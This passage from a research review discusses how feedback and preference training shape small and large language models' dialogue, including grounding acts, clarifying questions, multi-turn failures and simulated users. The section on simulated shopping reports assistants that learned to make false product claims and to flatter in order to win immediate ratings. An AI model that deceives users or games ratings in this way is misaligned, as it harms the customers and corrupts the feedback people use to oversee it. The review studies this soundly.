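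Warm responses also led to longer utterances, and rewarding closeness in meaning led to more content words and a more varied vocabulary than the other reactions did. After training on structural alignment, the models wrote sentences such as "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". These are grammatical, and a model can make fewer errors by relying on a few safe patterns like this.

None of this training could have taught the models much about a situation. The reward models scored the child's utterance without the rest of the conversation, so the score did not depend on whether there was a turtle. The researchers also evaluated the models on utterances written with no preceding conversation. The experiment is informative about grammar, but a model could get the highest possible reward without representing a dialogue state.

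### Being understood and staying on the subject

In 2025, Stöpler and colleagues designed a reward that depends on content. As Padovani and colleagues describe the experiment, a speaker model summarizes a passage, and a listener model answers a question about it using only the summary. The speaker receives a reward if the answer is right, and the listener's parameters stay fixed. The reward changed how the speaker wrote but did not improve its results on language tests.

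This design is closer to a verifiable reward than to a judge's preference, because a summary with the wrong facts will usually lead to a wrong answer. But the speaker still doesn't have to understand the passage, since copying out the right sentence would be enough. A harder version could allow only a short summary and ask about something the passage implies but doesn't state, such as which box is empty after several moves.

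In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small models to respond to what their partner has just said, a quality called contingency. They started from a 125-million-parameter model trained on BabyLM's 100 million words. When they asked this model what it likes to do in summer, it answered "What's the matter?" and then said it was getting angry.

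ContingentChat uses recorded telephone conversations. The small model continues a conversation, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters rewrites the continuation to make it coherent and less repetitive. The small model then learns to prefer the rewritten version through CPO or ORPO, two methods related to DPO. This process repeats for five rounds, each with new conversations.

Afterwards, people rated ten conversations of eight turns each between the trained models and the teacher. The models whose training texts were 1,024 tokens long passed on grammar and cohesion but failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. Those with texts of 4,096 tokens failed on all six. The teacher's turns in these conversations failed on the same four qualities as the 1,024-token models, which may mean even a capable model struggles to keep a conversation going with models like these.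 The ratings cover only models that had already had preference training, so they don't measure how much it helped.

On BLiMP, the CPO model with the shorter texts scored 75.7%, compared with 70.5% for an ordinary pretrained model. It is doubtful that preference training caused this difference, because every model with 1,024-token texts scored between 75% and 76%, whichever teacher and preference method it had. In one series, Salhan and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter teacher whose language became more difficult each round, and the small model's score fell slightly, from 76.0% after the first round to 75.2% after the fifth. If preference training were improving the model's grammar, later rounds should have raised the score. The pretrained model probably differed in some other way, such as the length of its training texts.

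The same comparison gives another reason to distrust entity-tracking scores at this size. The two models with 4,096-token texts scored about 41% on entity tracking, well above the 27% of those with shorter texts, but they scored only about 56% on BLiMP and failed every quality in the human ratings. Models this poor at language are unlikely to be better than the others at following objects between boxes.

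### Why so little carries over

One explanation is that the models had learned too little from text for feedback to build on. Liu and colleagues' models produced many non-words and varied widely between runs when pretrained on only 100,000 words, and the rewards had consistent effects only from 1 million words. Salhan and colleagues report that models trained on fewer than 100 million words could not sustain a conversation with the teacher. This explanation seems the most likely one for world knowledge, because even the models trained on 100 million words scored close to chance on EWoK. Similarly, the Rubik's Cube networks that never solved a cube had no success to learn from. But none of these experiments gave the same feedback to a model large enough to pass EWoK, so the explanation remains untested for world knowledge.

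It can't be the whole explanation for grammar. Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on the kinds of sentence pairs found in BLiMP and Zorro, a similar test limited to words that occur in CHILDES. With this reward, the same small models improved on both tests, so they could learn more from this training method than they had learned from the caregivers' reactions. The improvement is an upper limit rather than a realistic result, because a reward built from the tests' own kinds of sentences gives the models unusually direct help. Still, it suggests that the content of the reward matters a great deal, as did the earlier finding that real replies helped llamalogue while Llama's replies hardly helped.

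The tests are also part of the problem. According to Fourtassi, at least 40% of children's grammatical errors leave out a required element, as in "Need some milk", and BLiMP and Zorro don't target such errors. A model could therefore learn to stop dropping the subject without any change in its score. Before any feedback, llamalogue scored 65.5% on Zorro but only 56.1% on BLiMP, probably because family conversations contain few of the words and constructions that BLiMP uses. Liu and colleagues propose building new tests around the errors that children and models make.

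That defence works less well for knowledge of the world. A reward for fewer requests for clarification targets how the model speaks, so a hidden improvement in speech is plausible. Neither the caregivers' reactions nor the preferred replies were chosen to teach the models where objects are or what happens to them, so there is little reason to suspect a hidden improvement in that knowledge. Feedback meant to teach it would have to depend on the situation. For example, a reward for answering "under the bed" could be high when the transcript puts the cat there and low when the cat has since gone out into the garden.

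## What human preferences do to the quality of conversation

Whether a reply is good often depends on something only the other person knows. Suppose a customer has a table for two on Friday at six and writes, "Can you change it to seven?" This could mean seven o'clock or seven people, so a good waiter would check. If the waiter had guessed seven o'clock and the customer later mentioned more guests, a good waiter would notice the misunderstanding and fix it. The customer needs a table of the right size at the right time as well as a friendly exchange.

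Preference training has made models' answers more pleasing. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on example answers and then on human preferences, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained shopping assistants on preferences. Simulated customers grew steadily more satisfied, but their purchases suited them less and less.

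### Checking what the other person means

People in conversation use grounding acts to build common ground, which is what they mutually take to be known and agreed. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues counted three kinds in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). A clarifying question checks what someone meant ("Seven people?"), a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood ("Is it a birthday?"), and an acknowledgement only signals understanding ("I see").

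The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade people to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message in the same role. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the original messages and GPT-3.5's.

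On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. The gap varied widely. In emotional support, the model asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of messages, compared with 27.9% for people. In the lessons, the figures were almost equal, at 11.6% and 12.0%.

A model could also ask plenty of questions at the wrong moments. To measure timing, the researchers used Cohen's kappa,

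$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model and the person make the same choice about using an act, and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. If a person asks follow-up questions in 28% of messages and a model in 16%, chance agreement is $0.28 \times 0.16 + 0.72 \times 0.84$, or about 65%. If they actually agree 70% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.14.

To find out what preference training contributes, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on example conversations and then trained it with DPO. The table shows the model's results on emotional support.

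| | People | Mistral before DPO | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| $\kappa$, follow-up questions | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| $\kappa$, acknowledgements | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| $\kappa$, clarifying questions | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The $\kappa$ values for people compare people with each other. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces grounding acts, but this table shows a reduction only in follow-up questions. Each message has a single label, so the rates can be added, and their total rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. The margins of error for each act also overlap.

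The evidence about when in training agreement with people fell is stronger. It fell for all three acts over ten copies of the model saved during DPO, with correlations between $-0.70$ and $-0.89$, but showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers started DPO from the fine-tuned copy with the highest agreement, so some decline was likely anyway, though probably not a steady one.

The judgements used for Mistral were artificial, so the experiment is weak evidence about human preferences. Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama models with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on human feedback. In those models, DPO lowered the rate of grounding acts by an average of 12.1% and agreement with people by 42.5%. PPO lowered the rate by 7.0% and agreement by 39.0%. Preference training therefore seems to make models worse at judging when to check, but its effect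 on how often they check depends on the model and the act.

Prompting GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts raised its rate of follow-up questions in emotional support to 42.3%, far above the human rate. Agreement on follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26, but agreement on clarifying questions was slightly worse than chance.

These models are all from 2023 or earlier. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) later found that GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15% of ambiguous questions. GPT-4o has since been superseded, and current models may ask more often.

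### Why a useful question loses a comparison

The payoff from a clarifying question comes after the customer answers it, but judges usually compare single replies. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that "seven" means seven o'clock. The right booking is worth 3 to the customer, a wrong one is worth −3, and answering a question costs 0.5 in time and patience. If the assistant guesses, the expected value is

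$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-3) = 1.2$$

If the model asks first and then books correctly, the value is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge who scores the whole conversation would prefer the question 79% of the time.

A judge who scores only the next reply would compare a guessed booking worth 1.2 with a question worth −0.5, because the question hasn't yet helped the customer, and would prefer the guess 85% of the time. A judge who didn't notice that "seven" was ambiguous would value the guess at 3 and prefer it 97% of the time. Training on either judge's choices would make the model ask fewer questions.

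With these payoffs, though, the assistant should make the change without asking if it is more than about 92% sure what the customer means.

The argument assumes that judges ignore how the conversation continues. If they look ahead, as Knox and colleagues argue people do, they will give the question some credit. But in the preference data that Shaikh and colleagues used for Mistral, questions were less common in the preferred answers (13.8%) than in the rejected ones (18.4%). Some of the rejected questions may have been pointless.

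Wu and colleagues give an example in which the two ways of judging produce opposite rankings. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply is a program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other is a question about what the user needs. A language model used to judge helpfulness rated the first reply higher, but a score that included the next two or three simulated turns was much higher for the question.

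### Getting lost over several messages

A wrong guess can also affect the rest of a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 tasks, such as writing programs or database queries, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one task, Jay needs 60 snowballs for a fight and makes 20 an hour, and only the last piece mentions that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before then will give three hours instead of the correct five.

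All 15 models did worse when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once, by an average of 39%. Giving them the same pieces as a list in one message preserved 95% of their performance, so splitting the task had lost little information.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When tasks were spread over several messages, ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve a task, but their success varied much more from one attempt to the next. They tended to propose full solutions too early and then build on their own mistakes.

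Forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the simulated user repeated everything said so far in each message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose only from 59% to 65%, still below the 93% it scored when it received the whole task at once.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree with Laban and colleagues about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, they attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability, and report that their method for closing this gap substantially reduces the loss. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a model that misreads an incomplete request will also tend to answer too early.

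Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with five models in September. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Qwen3-14B had the largest loss, 0.224.

They then tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the problem. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but it rose by 0.223 when the model wrote commands for software tools and fell by 0.133 when it wrote programs. Early drafts probably help with programming, whereas a wrong guess in a command can carry over into the next one. Replacing the replies with filler of the same length worked equally well on a smaller set of conversations, so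 the improvement did not come just from shortening the text.

On tasks with a right or wrong result, the edit turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures. Some of these reversals may be random. When the researchers ran 60 selected edits three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

These two experiments don't show that preference training causes models to get lost, because they tested finished assistants without comparing them to the same models before that training.

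### Rewarding questions with a simulated user

If judges undervalue questions because they don't see the rest of the conversation, developers can simulate it. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model question a larger model that was playing a person with particular tastes and circumstances. GPT-4, which had the description of that person, wrote an ideal answer $g$ to the person's request $t$. The score of a conversation $s$ was

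$$\log p_{\text{start}}(g \mid t, s)$$

where $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability that the original Mistral model gives to the ideal answer after reading the conversation. If the person asks for a pasta recipe and is vegetarian, a question about diet makes the ideal recipe more predictable and so raises the score.

For each request and person, Andukuri and colleagues simulated ten conversations with at most three rounds of questions. They fine-tuned the model on the best of the ten, then repeated this with the improved model. After two rounds of training, its answers won 72% of comparisons with the original model's. The method is supervised fine-tuning on selected conversations rather than preference training, but it rewards a question for its later effect.

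The model also had to learn when to stop asking questions. When the researchers trained it only on questions, it got worse at answering. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers made it invent details, presumably because those answers used facts about the person that had never come up in the conversation. The researchers solved both problems by including the model's own final answers in the training data.

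CollabLLM extends the idea to preference training. For a conversation so far $h$ and a possible reply $m$, the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\big[R(h, m, f)\big]$$

where $f$ is a simulated continuation and $R$ scores the whole conversation. $R$ adds the success of the task to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, and subtracts a penalty for length. In the booking example, a reward of this kind would be 2.5 for the question and 1.2 for the guess.

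Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in several ways. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and the version trained with DPO on new simulated conversations.

| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the intended text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
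| Correct answers in mathematics | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

On the document task, rewards that accounted for later turns also worked better than rewards for the immediate reply. Whether DPO discourages questions therefore depends on what the preferences compare, not on DPO itself.

In a test where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%, but one participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

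The trained model may ask for clarification too often in general. On the test of ambiguous questions, it asked 53% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original. With the payoffs from the booking example, asking about an ambiguous message gains 1.3 and asking about a clear one loses 0.5, so the change would help customers on balance if more than about 16% of their messages were ambiguous.

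### When the simulated user is wrong

Simulated users are probably more patient than real ones. Suppose some customers give up when the assistant asks what "seven" means, and so lose 0.5 and get no new booking. If a share $q$ of them give up, the question is worth

$$2.5(1-q) - 0.5q = 2.5 - 3q$$

Guessing is worth 1.2, so asking is still better unless more than 43% of customers leave. But if the assistant is 90% sure what the customer means, guessing is worth 2.4, and asking is worse once about 3% leave. Training in a simulator where every customer answers would therefore make the assistant ask too often when it is fairly sure.

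The study with 201 people can't rule this out. Participants received $10 per conversation and had to continue for at least eight turns, so they had a reason not to give up. The study does show that training with a simulated user can help real people who stay. Andukuri and colleagues found that their model's questions also worked with other simulated people, but language models played those people too and may have been just as cooperative.

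Tests with simulated users can also make conversation look easier than it is. Laban and colleagues note that their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and rarely did anything unexpected, so they think real conversations may go worse.

### Learning what the judge will believe

Liang and colleagues studied conversations in a simulated shop, where the assistant knows the features of three products and the customer has to ask about them. If the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it, the honest answer is that none is suitable.

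They scored the real benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

Suppose the assistant falsely claims that the cheapest television has 8K, and this makes the customer 90% sure that it does. The customer then expects a benefit of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, compared with 0 after the honest answer. If the customer rated the assistant at this point, the lie would score higher than the honest answer, even though the actual benefit is −1.

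Lang and colleagues showed in theory that training can reward an assistant for changing what the judge believes. Liang and colleagues later observed this in Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which learned to make false claims about products.

Their remedy is to simulate what happens after the purchase and tell the judge the outcome before asking for a rating. A larger Llama model played both the customer and the judge during training. The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 with 200 people, who rated the assistant once after choosing and again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable.

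| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after choosing, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned the outcome. Ordinary ratings would not have revealed which one was misleading them.

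The simulated outcomes may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors give the assistant no reason to deceive, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said. Claiming that a television has 8K cannot change whether the simulated television has it. But the assistant could learn to exploit a consistent mistake in the simulation. If the simulator wrongly assumed that every expensive television had 8K, training would reward the assistant for recommending expensive ones.

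Judging by outcomes also works only if the judge sees the relevant outcome. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing got no further information, so they could not tell whether the assistant had talked them out of a suitable product.

Flattery can exploit immediate ratings in a similar way, because people may rate an assistant highly for agreeing with them. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research that treats flattery as a way of gaming the reward, and one participant in the CollabLLM study complained that the original Llama model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But agreement is only flattery if it doesn't depend on whether the person is right, and we can't tell that from a complaint like this.

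*RLHS* reports a small effect. On a test of flattery where lower scores are better, Llama 3 scored 0.685 before the shopping training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on simulated outcomes. The test is demanding because the training used only shopping conversations, but differences this small are weak evidence. Simulated outcomes should also help less when flattery has no quick consequence. Someone who buys a bad television is disappointed immediately, but someone who is told that a weak poem is brilliant may never find out otherwise.

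### Training on simulated states of mind

Developers can train a model on replies written with knowledge of the user's thoughts, instead of rewarding questions or outcomes. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) simulates a user with a written record of goals, mood, concerns and trust in the assistant. The record changes after every turn. One language model uses it to write the user's messages, and another, called the Oracle, reads it before writing the assistant's replies. The model in training sees only the conversation and learns to imitate the Oracle.

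This training was supervised fine-tuning and used no preference judgements. The training set contained 3,312 examples of dialogue and 4,932 of questions and answers about simulated users. The table shows the change in percentage points for three models on two kinds of test. In the first kind, the model must write replies that respect a user's stated or implied preferences. In the second, it must say what a character in a story believes or will do.

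| Model | Following preferences | Predicting beliefs | Predicting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | +33.4 | +13.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +40.9 | +24.8 | +17.8 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | +26.6 | −8.2 | −7.0 |

OLMo got much better at following preferences but worse at working out beliefs, so better personal replies don't require better general reasoning about minds. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama on the dialogues alone, it scored 66% on following preferences, versus 23% when they trained it on the questions and answers alone. The questions and answers were more useful for reasoning about minds.

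Wang and colleagues describe the simulated mental states as control variables, not measurements of real users. Reviewers judged 98% of the 1,240 conversations they checked acceptable, but they were assessing whether the conversations were coherent and fitted the simulated user. If the simulator misrepresents how people become worried or lose trust, the conversations can pass this check and models trained on them can still learn the mistake. The researchers also didn't probe the trained models' hidden states, so it is unclear whether training improved the models' representation of the user or only their replies.

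An Oracle with access to the user's intent also rarely needs to ask a clarifying question. If "seven" means seven o'clock in 70% of the simulated conversations and seven people in the rest, the Oracle can make the right change every time. A model that imitates it perfectly, but sees only the message, will change the hour 70% of the time and the number of guests 30% of the time. It will be right in 58% of cases ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), which is worse than always choosing seven o'clock and much worse than asking.
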